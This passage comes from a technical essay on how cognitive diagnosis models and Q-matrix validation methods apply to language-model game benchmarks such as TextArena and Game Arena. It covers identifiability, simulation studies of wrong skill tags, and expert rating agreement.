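$$p_k^{\min} = \sum_{G:\ \text{all have } k} P(G \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_k^{\max} = p_k^{\min} + \sum_{G:\ \text{mixed on } k} P(G \mid x).$$

The procedure credits the player with the skill if the lower limit is above 0.5, denies it if the upper limit is below 0.5, and otherwise leaves the player unclassified. In the three-game example, the player with three losses had a 0.47 probability of being able to bluff, with limits of 0.001 and 0.94, so that player stays unclassified. The upper limit is 0.32 for the player who won the first game and lost the two bluffing games, so the evaluator can reasonably conclude that this player can't bluff.

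Ignoring the problem can produce numbers that look precise but are arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 people taking a six-task test of three skills, in which the third skill appeared only together with the second. They fitted ordinary DINA ten times from random starting values, and the estimated probability that a person with no correct answers had the third skill ranged from 0.04 to 0.89. Ordinary DINA misclassified between 19% and 44% of people on this skill. The cautious procedure misclassified 4% but left 56% unclassified.

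The fraction test has the same weakness. Its eight skills allow 256 profiles, but the test sorts them into only 58 groups, two of which contain 64 profiles each. For an estimated 15% of pupils, the test shows only that they lack two particular skills. It gives information about the skill of simplifying before subtracting for just 48% of pupils.

If a task has to combine skills, Zhang and colleagues advise pairing the skill of interest with basic skills that most people have. A bluffing test for language models could follow this advice by stating in the prompt that the model's hand is worthless, that the opponent folds to a believable bet, and what the odds are, so the model wouldn't need other skills to work these out. It would still have to read the instructions and make a legal move, but nearly all current models can do that.

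### Learning the table from results

So far we have assumed that the table is correct. Liu, Xu and Ying (2010), in *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix*, asked whether one could also infer the table from the results. For each candidate table, their method finds the best-fitting share of people with each skill profile, then predicts how many people should solve each task and each combination of tasks. It chooses the table whose predictions are closest to the observed numbers.

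Liu and colleagues proved that, as the number of people grows, the probability of finding the true table approaches 1, except that the columns may come out in a different order. The proof assumes that the true table is complete, that at least two tasks require each skill, that every profile occurs in the population, and that the guess probabilities are known. Their later paper on learning item-attribute relationships extended the result to unknown slips and guesses. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, gave exact conditions for identifying the table and the other quantities together. Part of their motivation was that expert-made tables are subjective and may be wrong.

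For a game benchmark, the assumption that every skill profile occurs may be the hardest to satisfy. If every model that can bluff can also persuade, and vice versa, the results can't show whether a game requires bluffing, persuasion or both. Language models that improve at everything together come close to this case. There are also more than 10²¹³ possible tables to search, since a table of 71 games and ten skills has 710 yes-or-no entries.

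A more realistic use is to check part of an expert's table. Liu and colleagues suggest treating the columns for easily recognised skills as known and estimating only the columns for subtle skills. If experts can confirm one task for each skill that requires only that skill, the method can check the remaining tasks one at a time. But it can't make up for a lack of single-skill tasks, because the proof relies on them.

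### What TextArena's table can separate

Guertler and colleagues list skill tags for 71 games. Only two games have a single tag. Memory Game is tagged with memory, and Pit, which the paper marks as not fully implemented, is tagged with uncertainty estimation. The other eight skills, including bluffing and persuasion, never appear alone, so TextArena's table is incomplete under DINA.

Seventeen games have the persuasion tag and 13 have the bluffing tag. Seven have both: Poker, Secret Mafia, Truth and Deception, the two-player blind auction, Letter Auction, Jaipur and Monopoly. Of the 23 games with at least one of the two tags, all except Letter Auction, in which players bid for letters to form words, also have the theory-of-mind tag.

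The table below shows what this means for a player that has all seven of the other skills.

| Theory of mind | Bluffing | Persuasion | Expected wins among the 23 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none |
| no | yes | no | none |
| no | no | yes | none |
| no | yes | yes | Letter Auction only |
| yes | no | no | none |
| yes | yes | no | 6 games |
| yes | no | yes | 10 games |
| yes | yes | yes | all 23 games |

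If the player has theory of mind, the games separate bluffing from persuasion quite well. If it doesn't, DINA can't distinguish between players that can only bluff, only persuade, or do neither. A player that can do both differs from these three in only one game.

Game results reveal less about players that lack several skills. The nine skills other than bluffing can be present or absent in 512 combinations. In 272 of them, adding the ability to bluff would not change the expected result of any game. The same is true of persuasion in 268 of the 512 combinations of the other nine skills. The 1,024 possible profiles fall into 347 groups, each made up of profiles with the same expected results in every game.

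These counts include unfinished games. Without four unfinished bluffing games (Duopolistic Competition, Escalation Game, Jaipur and Monopoly), the number of combinations rises from 272 to 320. The first two matter most because each requires only one skill besides theory of mind and bluffing.

The counts also depend on which version of the tags is right. The written list tags the dice game Pig with memory, while the table tags it with logical reasoning. Under the list's tag, Pig would separate a player that has only memory and uncertainty estimation from one that can also plan strategically, but under the table's tag no game does. The table also gives Othello a logical-reasoning tag that the list omits, and removing it would raise the number of groups from 347 to 401.

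TextArena already has far more than three games per skill, so its table would meet all of Gu and Xu's conditions if its developers finished Pit and added one single-skill game for each of the other eight skills. The hard part would be designing a game that requires only bluffing or only persuasion.

The troublesome profiles may not exist. If no player can bluff without a model of the opponent, there is no need to distinguish a bluffer without theory of mind from a player with neither skill. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* (2018) shows that a table may not need all the single-skill tasks when some profiles can't occur. In the table above, removing the players that bluff or persuade without theory of mind would leave five profiles, all of which TextArena could separate.

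But the results can't confirm that these profiles are missing, because they are the ones the games fail to separate. There is also some reason to think they exist. The poker player who bluffs with one in three of her pot-sized bets doesn't need to know what her opponent believes. A language model could learn such a rule from poker books and bluff well without any theory of mind.

### When skills add up

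Most games probably don't follow DINA's strict "and" rule, and additive models can distinguish all skill profiles with some tables that DINA can't. Köhn and Chiu illustrate this with three tasks, each of which requires a different pair of three skills. Under DINA, a person with one skill looks the same as a person with none, since every task requires two. Under an additive rule, each skill raises the chance of success in two of the three tasks, and the expected results differ for every profile.

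For additive models, Köhn and Chiu replace the single-skill tasks with two weaker requirements. First, the table must have as many *linearly independent* rows as skills, meaning rows where none is a sum of multiples of the others. Second, the effects of different skills must not cancel out, as they would if one skill helped exactly as much in every task as two other skills together. Köhn and Chiu expect such cancellation to be rare. TextArena has ten linearly independent rows even without the unfinished games, so an additive model could separate all 1,024 profiles unless effects cancel out.

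This is a strong reply to the objection that TextArena never tests bluffing alone. But it works only if bluffing helps even players who lack other skills. In a general model such as G-DINA, DINA's requirements apply again if a game follows the "and" rule. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* therefore uses a weaker standard, *generic* identifiability, which allows identifiability to fail at exceptional parameter values. Under this standard, 2*K* + 1 tasks would be enough even if every task listed every skill, or 21 tasks for ten skills. But some groups of players would then have interchangeable labels, so the evaluator would not know which group was which.

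Skills that come in degrees, as bluffing surely does, bring a further requirement. *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the table for recovering each such skill in additive models. A line of algebra shows what can go wrong. Let $\theta_T$ and $\theta_B$ be a player's levels of theory of mind and bluffing, and let $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_B$ be their weights in some game. For any number *c*,

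$$\lambda_T\theta_T + \lambda_B\theta_B = (\lambda_T - c\lambda_B)\,\theta_T + \lambda_B\,(\theta_B + c\,\theta_T).$$

The right side predicts the same results as the left, but its "bluffing" scale now contains some theory of mind. If every bluffing game also has the theory-of-mind tag, this rewriting works in all of them, and we can't tell from the results which scale is real. A bluffing game without that tag rules out the rewriting, because theory of mind must have zero weight in that game. TextArena has one such game, Letter Auction.

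With graded skills, TextArena can therefore separate bluffing from theory of mind only because one bidding game isn't tagged for theory of mind. That omission is doubtful, since bidding well against an opponent seems to involve guessing what the opponent wants. If someone added the tag, a high bluffing score could partly reflect theory of mind, and we couldn't tell how much, however many games were played.

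### Recovering a column does not name it

Even when a table meets every condition, the data contain no information about what the skills mean, as Liu and colleagues note. Their method can therefore recover the columns only up to their order. The results may show that some games share a requirement and which players meet it, but the person who made the table supplies the requirement's name.

Suppose that every game tagged "bluffing" rewards players for keeping their cards or roles secret, and that some models reveal theirs. A column that separates the models that keep secrets from those that don't could then be perfectly recoverable from the results. A benchmark could label this column "bluffing", and every estimate and measure of fit would be the same as if the label were correct.

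## Simulation studies of wrong entries and their repair

Experts usually fill in a Q-matrix by hand, and some of their entries will be wrong. The effect of these errors is hard to measure with real players, because nobody knows for certain which skills a game requires or which skills a player has. In a simulation, researchers make up the true Q-matrix and each artificial player's skill profile, then generate wins and losses from a model such as DINA. They then change some entries in the Q-matrix, analyse the same results with the faulty version, and count how many players get the wrong profile.

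The accuracy in these studies is closer to a best case than to what one should expect from a game benchmark, because simulated players follow the statistical model exactly and real players don't.

### How wrong entries show up as slips and guesses

This example uses the same two skills as the earlier one, modelling the opponent (T) and bluffing (B). We assume that the four profiles are equally common, that the true slip is 0.1 and the true guess is 0.2, and that the evaluator already knows from other games which skills each player has.

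An *overspecified* row lists a skill that the game does not need. Say a game requires only T, but the table lists T and B. DINA then compares the players who have both skills with everybody else. Players with both skills win 90% of the time, so the slip stays at 0.1. Everybody else includes players with neither skill and players with only B, who win 20% of the time, but it also includes players with only T, who win 90% of the time. The apparent guess is their average:

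$$g' = \frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9}{3} \approx 0.43.$$

An *underspecified* row omits a skill that the game needs. Say a game requires both skills, but the table lists only T. Players without T still win 20% of the time, so the guess stays at 0.2. Half of the players with T can also bluff and win 90% of the time, while the other half win only 20%. The apparent slip is

$$s' = 1 - \frac{0.9 + 0.2}{2} = 0.45.$$

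Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, simulated a test with four independent skills and 15 tasks, one for each possible combination of skills. Deleting a skill from a task raised the task's estimated slip, and adding one raised its estimated guess. The effect was specific to the altered tasks, so an evaluator can tell which rows of the Q-matrix to check.

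Some changes removed whole combinations of skills from the table. One of the 12 conditions in Rupp and Templin's study deleted the fourth skill from every task that also required the third, according to Li's (2012) reading notes, *10/01/2012 Q-matrix misspecification*. Rupp and Templin found high misclassification rates among people whose combination of skills had been removed this way. A game benchmark could make a similar mistake if its designers treated bluffing and persuasion as alternatives and never tagged a game with both.

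Li also points out that the study gives no test for when a slip or guess is suspiciously large. This matters because the signs of a wrong entry are weaker when players who have one skill tend to have the other. If 40% of players have both skills, 40% have neither, and 10% have each skill alone, the apparent guess in the overspecified game is only 0.32, and the apparent slip in the underspecified game is 0.24. If no player had just one of the two skills, both signs would disappear. Language models that are good at one skill are often good at the others, so a wrong entry may leave little trace in their results.

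A high slip does not prove that the row omits a skill, because refusals can also raise the slip. If the table correctly lists T and B, but half of the players with both skills refuse to bluff and win only 20% of the time, the slip is again 0.45.

### Credit for bluffs that never happened

An overspecified row can make a player that never bluffs appear able to bluff. In the earlier three-game example, game 1 required only T, while games 2 and 3 required both skills. Suppose the table is wrong and T alone is enough to win all three. A player that models its opponents well and never bluffs will then win all three games 73% of the time. After those three wins, an evaluator who trusts the table and uses the true slip and guess will calculate a 0.94 probability that the player can bluff. The correct probability is 0.50, the same as before any match, because none of the games tests bluffing.

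Estimating the guess from data helps somewhat. With an apparent guess of 0.43 in games 2 and 3, the probability that the player can bluff falls to 0.79. That is still much too high, because under the model each win remains more likely for a player with both skills than for one with T alone.

The opposite error damages the score for a different skill. Suppose games 2 and 3 require both skills, but the table lists only T. A player that has T but can't bluff will most often win game 1 and lose the other two. With a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, the evaluator will calculate a probability of only 0.07 that the player has T. The missing bluffing tags cause it to mistake poor bluffing for poor judgment of opponents. With the apparent slip of 0.45 for games 2 and 3, the probability is 0.59, which leaves the question open.

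TextArena's weighted average has no slip or guess parameters, so it gives no sign that a tag is wrong. This is a good reason to fit a model like DINA to the results, even if the benchmark keeps publishing weighted averages.

### How many players get the wrong profile

Most simulations use far more people than a game benchmark has models. Oka and Okada (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts*, simulated groups of 20, 40 or 160 people to imitate school classes and year groups. Their tests had 20 or 40 tasks and four or five skills. Slip and guess probabilities were below 0.15 for good tasks and between 0.25 and 0.40 for poor ones. In the table of skills each task needs, they made 0%, 10% or 20% of the entries wrong, leaving out needed skills as often as they added unneeded ones. They created 100 data sets for each condition. The table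 below shows how often DINA, fitted by maximum likelihood, got a person's whole profile right, averaged over the sample sizes and numbers of skills.

| Test | Correct table | 10% wrong entries | 20% wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good tasks | 85.6% | 76.8% | 58.1% |
| 40 good tasks | 95.0% | 88.6% | 77.9% |
| 20 poor tasks | 23.4% | 20.5% | 17.7% |
| 40 poor tasks | 32.5% | 27.3% | 22.5% |

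With good tasks, wrong entries reduced accuracy less for single skills than for whole profiles. When 20% of entries were wrong in the 20-task test, DINA still classified people correctly on 88% of skills, down from 96%. This figure is more relevant to an evaluator who cares only about bluffing, and it is fairly reassuring. But it is an average over skills, and accuracy on bluffing would be lower if the bluffing column had more than its share of errors.

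Poor tasks are a bigger problem than wrong entries. With 20 poor tasks and a correct table, DINA classified 68% of single skills correctly. The share of people with each skill ranged from about a sixth to five sixths in these simulations, so always choosing the more common state, without using the test results, would have been right 70% of the time. Luck-heavy games are also poor tasks. If players with the required skills win a short poker match 65% of the time and the others win it 35% of the time, both the slip and the guess are 0.35.

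Oka and Okada also never changed the entries for tasks that required a single skill, so even their faulty tables stayed complete. TextArena has almost no such tasks, so the same share of wrong entries could do more damage there.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. *The Impact of Q-matrix Misspecification and Model Misuse on Classification Accuracy* (Gao, Miller and Liu, 2017) compares missing and unneeded skills under G-DINA, the more general model in which skills can combine in different ways. The simulations used 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people and a test of four skills with 14 or 28 tasks. In the 28-task version, the errors were all in the first half. The figures below are for 5,000 people and moderately correlated skills.

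| Table used in the analysis | Whole profiles correct, 14 tasks | Whole profiles correct, 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.7% | 89.3% |
| Unneeded skill added to six tasks | 72.5% | 89.3% |
| Needed skill removed from six tasks | 54.2% | 85.0% |
| Seven skills added and seven removed | 48.1% | 83.4% |

Adding a skill did almost no harm because G-DINA can estimate that an unneeded skill has no effect, but it can't estimate an effect for a skill that the row omits. *Modification indices for diagnostic classification models* (Brown and Templin, 2020) reports that Choi and colleagues had also found missing skills particularly damaging in 2010.

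An evaluator who is unsure about a bluffing tag should therefore include it, provided that the model is flexible and there are enough players to fit it. Including it would be risky under DINA, which treats every skill in the row as necessary, and under a weighted average, where every tagged game adds to the score. TextArena's designers would do better to leave a doubtful bluffing tag out.

Adding more people barely improved accuracy. With the mixed errors and 14 tasks, going from 500 to 5,000 people raised the share of correct profiles from 46.7% to 48.1%, while adding 14 correctly tagged tasks raised it to 83.4%. Başokçu reached a similar result in 2014 with samples of 30 to 400 people. Oka and Okada report that smaller samples reduced accuracy moderately, but the quality of the Q-matrix mattered much more. This is partly good news for a game benchmark, because a few extra games with well-tested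 tags may help more than hundreds of extra models.

Kunina-Habenicht, Rupp and Wilhelm studied log-linear models with wrong Q-matrices in 2012. Kunina-Habenicht's dissertation, *Theoretical and practical considerations for implementing diagnostic classification models*, reports that a large share of people got the wrong profile when the Q-matrix was faulty. Statistics that compare the overall fit of different models were sensitive to severe errors. An acceptable overall fit is therefore weak evidence that every tag is right, so an evaluator has to check the rows one by one.

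### Checking a row against the results

The usual way to check a row is to estimate every player's skills from all the games, then try different rows for one game and see which best explains who won it. The main methods differ in how they define "best".

De la Torre proposed a measure for DINA in 2008. Terzi and de la Torre (2018), in *An Iterative Method for Empirically-Based Q-Matrix Validation*, describe it as the difference in the chance of success between people who have every skill in the row and people who don't:

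$$\delta_j = (1 - s_j) - g_j .$$

The correct row should give the largest difference, δ. With ten skills there are 1,023 possible rows for each game, so de la Torre also offered a shortcut. It starts with the single skill that gives the largest δ and adds another only if δ rises by more than a set amount. For a game that needs three of the ten skills, this takes at most 34 comparisons. Terzi and de la Torre note that the full search tends to choose rows with too many skills, and that it isn't clear how large an increase the shortcut should require.

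de la Torre and Chiu (2015), in *A General Method of Empirical Q-matrix Validation*, extended the idea to G-DINA, where success can vary between several groups of players. Their index is the variance of the groups' success probabilities,

$$\varsigma_j^2 = \sum_{l} w_l\,\bigl(P_{jl} - \bar P_j\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $w_l$ is the share of players in group *l*, $P_{jl}$ is that group's chance of success in game *j*, and $\bar P_j$ is the average chance. If a row separates strong players from weak ones, the groups differ a lot and the index is high. Adding a skill can never lower it, so the method divides the index for each row by the index for the row that lists every skill. It then chooses the shortest row for which this share exceeds a cut-off, which de la Torre and Chiu set at 0.95.

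Chiu's residual method, from 2013, does without estimated slips and guesses. It assigns each player to the profile whose ideal responses are closest to the player's results, then adds up the squared differences between actual and ideal results for each game:

$$RSS_j = \sum_i (X_{ij} - \eta_{ij})^2 .$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\eta_{ij}$ is the ideal response. The method takes the game with the largest sum, gives it the row that makes its sum smallest, and repeats until the table stops changing.

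The table below shows the results of all three methods on the two games from the start of this section, again assuming that the evaluator knows every player's skills. The residual is averaged over players.

| Skills the game requires | Row tried | δ | Share of variance | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | 0.70 | 100% | 0.15 |
| T | B | 0.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| T | T and B | 0.47 | 100% | 0.35 |
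| T and B | T | 0.35 | 33% | 0.33 |
| T and B | B | 0.35 | 33% | 0.33 |
| T and B | T and B | 0.70 | 100% | 0.18 |

All three give the right row for both games. For the game that requires only T, two rows explain all the variance, and de la Torre and Chiu's index correctly selects the shorter one.

The cut-off matters more in games where bluffing helps only a little. Suppose T raises the chance of winning by 60 percentage points and B adds a smaller amount, whether or not the player has T. With a cut-off of 0.95, the method keeps the bluffing tag only if B adds at least 14 points. A game in which good bluffing adds 10 points would lose the tag, although 10 points is a large advantage over many matches.

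Nájera, Sorrel and Abad tested the cut-off in 2019. Their paper, *Reconsidering cutoff points in the general method of empirical Q-matrix validation*, concludes that using a single value for all data is not acceptable. They also gave a formula for the best value, which Nájera, Sorrel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness in Q-Matrix Validation Using an Iterative and Dynamic Procedure*, reproduce:

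$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = -0.405 + 2.867\,D + 0.000484\,N - 0.003316\,J .$$

*D* is the average difference in success between people with all the listed skills and people with none, *N* is the number of people, and *J* is the number of tasks. If the formula held for 57 language models and 30 games with an average difference of 0.7, the cut-off would be about 0.82. Bluffing would then have to add 28 points to keep its tag in the example above. With so few players, the method can reliably confirm only large effects.

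Brown and Templin's modification indices detect only missing skills. The evaluator fits the model with the existing table and then calculates, for each blank entry, how steeply the likelihood of the results would rise if the omitted skill had a small effect. A steep rise suggests that the skill belongs in the row. The test is one-sided because having a skill should not make success less likely. The test also saves computing time because the evaluator fits the model only once. In simulations, the rate of false alarms was close to the chosen level, and the test was very good at finding missing skills. To find unneeded skills, the evaluator needs another test, such as the Wald test, which checks whether the estimated effect of a listed skill could be zero.

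TextArena's table has at least 353 blank entries. Testing each one at the usual 5% level would wrongly flag about 18, even if the whole table were correct. An evaluator would have to use a stricter level, which would make real omissions harder to find.

### Repairing one row at a time

All of these checks depend on estimates of the players' skills, which come from the table being checked. De la Torre and Chiu recognised this problem and expected that real tables would always contain some errors. Their method still worked well when 5% of entries were wrong, and Nájera, Sorrel and Abad later found that it also worked well at 10%.

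Later methods repeat the check so that each correction improves the next round of skill estimates. Terzi and de la Torre calculate δ for each skill by itself and keep every skill whose δ is large enough relative to the highest one. In one of their examples, the three highest values were 0.40, 0.29 and 0.05, so they kept two skills. The method then updates the table, fits DINA again, and repeats the process until no row changes.

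The simulations used 1,000 and 2,000 people, 15 and 30 tasks, and five skills. Between 5% and 10% of the entries were wrong, which in the longer test could mean errors in half of the rows. With the best cut-off, at 0.5 or 0.6 of the highest δ, the method recovered 92% of the rows on average. This is a good result, but at the same rate TextArena's 71 games would have five or six wrong rows. Bluffing has only 13 tags, so one or two wrong rows there would matter.

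The simulation made all skill profiles equally common, which suits the method. Suppose instead that T and B are correlated, with 40% of players having both, 40% neither, and 10% each skill alone. In a game that requires only T, the δ for T is 0.70. Players who can bluff also win more often, but only because most of them have T, so the δ for B is 0.42. That is 60% of the highest value, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the method would add a bluffing tag to a game that doesn't involve bluffing.

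Nájera and colleagues change only one row in each round and then estimate the skills again. Each later change therefore rests on a slightly better table, whereas a method that changes many rows at once bases all its first-round changes on the original, faulty one. They also recalculate the cut-off in every round. Their procedure performed better than the alternatives in 96.5% of comparisons when the initial table had many errors.

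An evaluator can also estimate doubtful entries along with the rest of the model. DeCarlo's Bayesian version of DINA treats chosen entries as unknown and calculates the probability that each should be 1. The evaluator must decide in advance which entries are doubtful, and the method can't reveal errors in the rest. Other researchers estimate the whole table. *Scalable Bayesian Approach for the DINA Q-Matrix Estimation* (Oka and Okada, 2021) reports that a method by Chung recovered about 85% of entries in a difficult case with an incomplete table and few tasks.

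High percentages of this kind can be misleading for a rare tag. Only 13 of TextArena's 71 listed games have the bluffing tag, so a blank bluffing column would agree with the published one in 82% of games. Two more useful figures would be the share of true bluffing games that the method finds and the share of its bluffing tags that are correct.

### When most of the bluffing tags are wrong

Repeated checking works only if the initial table is good enough to estimate the skills roughly. Suppose a benchmark has four games tagged only with bluffing. Three require following a format instead, and only the fourth requires bluffing. Half of the players can follow the format, half can bluff, and the two skills are independent. The slip and guess probabilities are again 0.1 and 0.2.

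DINA will fit a single skill to the results of all four games. Following the format best explains three of them, so the players that DINA classifies as bluffers will mostly be the ones that follow the format. If DINA identifies the format-followers perfectly, the three wrongly tagged games will look like excellent tests of bluffing, each with a δ of 0.70 and an average residual of 0.15.

The fourth game will look faulty. The supposed bluffers win it 55% of the time, and so do the other models, so its δ is zero and its residual is 0.50. Chiu's method would start with this game because it has the largest residual. An evaluator who followed the statistics would remove the bluffing tag from the only game that tests bluffing. The table would then fit the results better, but its "bluffing" column would measure only whether a model follows the format.

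Changing one row at a time would not prevent this, since the evaluator would change the correct row first. More matches would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong correction. The simulations are also unlikely to reveal this kind of failure, because most of them place errors in the table at random, while experts are likely to repeat the same mistake. For example, they may give a bluffing tag to every game with hidden cards, including games that a careful player can win by counting cards.

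As with learning a table from results, the best protection is to keep the tags fixed for at least one game that experts can confirm tests bluffing. In the example, the three format games could then no longer outweigh the fourth without the conflict showing.

### Dozens of models instead of thousands of people

The repair methods above mostly come from studies with at least several hundred people, while the TextArena analysis had 57 models. Even if we knew each model's skills exactly, 57 models might be too few to show that a row is wrong.

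The game discussed above requires only T but has tags for T and B. If all four profiles are equally common, about 43 of the 57 models lack at least one of the two skills. With one match each, their apparent guess of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.08, so an evaluator could distinguish it from the true value of 0.2. If the skills are correlated as in the earlier example, about 34 models lack at least one skill, and their apparent guess is only 0.32. The standard error is still about 0.08, so the difference of 0.12 from the true value could easily be due to chance.

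In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the skills. In Oka and Okada's study of small samples, with 40 people and 20 good tasks, the typical error in DINA's estimated slips was 0.15, averaged over correct and faulty tables. This was as large as the highest true slip. Oka and Okada concluded that estimates of slips and guesses from such small samples are unreliable. A method that uses these estimates to find wrong entries will therefore often raise false alarms or miss real errors.

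Sen and Cohen's *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Diagnostic Classification Models* simulated samples of 50 to 5,000 people with three or five skills. The estimates were worse with fewer people and with more skills, and simpler models such as DINA did better than complex ones in small samples. TextArena has a small sample and ten skills, twice the maximum in these simulations.

Having language models play each game many times removes most of the luck from their win rates but doesn't add new skill profiles. Ten skills allow 1,024 profiles, but 57 models can have at most 57 of them, and models from the same developer may share most of their strengths and weaknesses.

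*Investigation of Missing Responses in Q-Matrix Validation* (Dai et al., 2018) found that missing answers reduced the accuracy of both methods it tested, one based on δ and one that does not estimate slips and guesses. The second did better in most conditions. Many models on an open leaderboard have never played some of the games, so an evaluator who wants to check the tags should first have a fixed group of models play all of them.

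### Why experts still have to approve the changes

Researchers who use these methods on real tests generally treat the results as suggestions. *The Development of an Instrument for Longitudinal Learning Diagnosis* describes a test of arithmetic with negative numbers and fractions, in three parallel versions. Experts thought that one question, "Which number minus 7 equals −10?", needed one skill. The validation method proposed adding three skills in the first version, a partly different set of three in the second, and one in the third. The experts rejected all the changes because the question clearly did not involve the proposed skills.

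They were probably right about most of them, since a real requirement should appear in every parallel version. But one skill did appear in all three versions. Pupils with that skill may simply have been better at arithmetic, or they may have used a method the experts had not thought of.

In *Beyond retrofitting*, a study of a reading test with 31 questions, a statistical check recommended changing six entries. The study made a change only if expert judgement, pupils' accounts of how they had answered, and a close reading of the question also supported it. This stricter standard seems right for games too, because each kind of evidence can catch errors that the others miss.

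Agreement between an estimated table and an expert's table is also encouraging, but it is limited evidence. *Uncovering Latent Structures* presents a method that estimates the Q-matrix together with the order in which people acquire the skills. On data from an English test, the estimated table matched the experts' in 95.2% of entries. Part of this agreement came from the third skill, whose column was all 1s because the other two skills presuppose it. Even a perfect match would not show that the skills are named correctly.

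Researchers need evidence from outside the test to check whether the skills are named correctly. Kunina-Habenicht's dissertation looked for such evidence using a new primary-school mathematics test with a Q-matrix defined in advance. Most of the diagnostic models did not fit acceptably, and the skill profiles added almost nothing to a single general-ability score in predicting pupils' mathematics marks.

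## How far experts agree on what a game tests

Game results can't show whether a column called "bluffing" has the right name, so the name depends on the judgement of whoever made the table. One way to test that judgement is to ask several experts separately and compare their answers. Plomecka and colleagues collected outside experts' ratings of the games in Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the competition platform Kaggle, and published how far the experts agreed.

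### Fifteen raters and ten games

The 15 raters were AI research scientists who volunteered from groups of game researchers and game enthusiasts, and none was an author of the paper. They rated how much each game demands on six dimensions: search and planning, tactical reasoning, spatial reasoning, uncertainty and belief, social and mental-state reasoning, and language. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, with a written description of both ends. For uncertainty and belief, 0 means that both players observe everything, and 5 means that play is essentially inferring what is hidden. The mean ratings form a kind of Q-matrix with graded values instead of ones and zeros.

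Each rater worked alone and skipped unfamiliar games. All 15 rated chess, checkers and poker, but only three rated the Coin Game and Lines of Action, a board game in which players try to join all their pieces into one group.

Working alone matters because discussion makes agreement look better than it is. In *AI GameStore* (2026), a benchmark of 100 games, three annotators also rated every game independently on seven capabilities, but then deliberated to resolve their disagreements. Deliberation can correct careless mistakes, but Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that settling doubts by consensus produces deceptively high agreement. Researchers who let their raters deliberate should therefore calculate agreement from the ratings made before the discussion.

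### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which Plomecka and colleagues use, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the things rated. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

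In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0, so they would agree on more than half of the items on average even if the labels were shuffled at random. The expected disagreement is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.44, and the observed disagreement is 0.40, so alpha is only about 0.10.

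On a scale from 0 to 5, a 4 and a 5 are closer to agreement than a 0 and a 5. The ordinal version of alpha accounts for this by basing the distance between two ratings on how many ratings in the data lie between them. Alpha also works when some raters skip items, because it only compares ratings of the same item.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give an example that resembles the Game Arena survey. Five observers read newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's prospects on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.48 if it ignores the order of the four points. Because most disagreements were only one step apart, the ordinal alpha is 0.76, which Hayes and Krippendorff call "a modest degree of reliability".

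*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) reproduces Krippendorff's benchmarks, under which an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower indicates poor agreement.

### Where the raters disagreed

The ordinal alpha for the whole Game Arena survey is 0.745, with a 95% interval from 0.725 to 0.824. By Krippendorff's benchmarks, that is high enough for tentative conclusions. The table below gives the number of raters, the ordinal alpha and the mean ratings for each game, starting with the games the raters considered most social.

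| Game | Raters | Alpha | Social | Belief | Language | Planning | Tactical | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 | 0.70 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Poker | 15 | 0.62 | 4.07 | 4.93 | 0.80 | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 |
| Coin Game | 3 | 0.44 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Word Association | 9 | 0.67 | 3.89 | 3.11 | 4.56 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| Dark Hex | 4 | 0.34 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
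| Dots and Boxes | 8 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Chess | 15 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 |
| Checkers | 15 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 4.40 | 3.53 | 3.47 |
| Four in a Row | 14 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 3.79 | 3.36 |
| Lines of Action | 3 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

Alpha is between 0.77 and 0.82 for the five board games in which players see everything, and between 0.34 and 0.70 for the five games with hidden information. The hidden-information games include all four games with a high social rating, so the experts agreed less about the games most relevant to a bluffing or deception score.

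The low figures for Dark Hex, a connection game in which players can't see each other's stones, and for the Coin Game are based on four and three raters respectively. Three ratings average 4.00 if all are 4, but also if they are 2, 5 and 5. With more raters, agreement might have been higher or lower.

Poker is different because all 15 experts rated it and most knew it well, yet its alpha is only 0.62. Almost all agreed on belief, since a mean of 4.93 from 15 whole-number ratings requires fourteen 5s and one 4. The disagreement must therefore be about the other five dimensions, but the published figures don't show how much of it concerns social reasoning.

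The published alphas cover the whole survey and each game, but not each dimension, although Krippendorff designed alpha to test one variable at a time. The alpha for chess, for example, mostly shows that the raters agreed that chess requires a lot of planning and hardly any language. An evaluator who wants to use the social scores needs to know whether the raters agreed on which games are more social than others.

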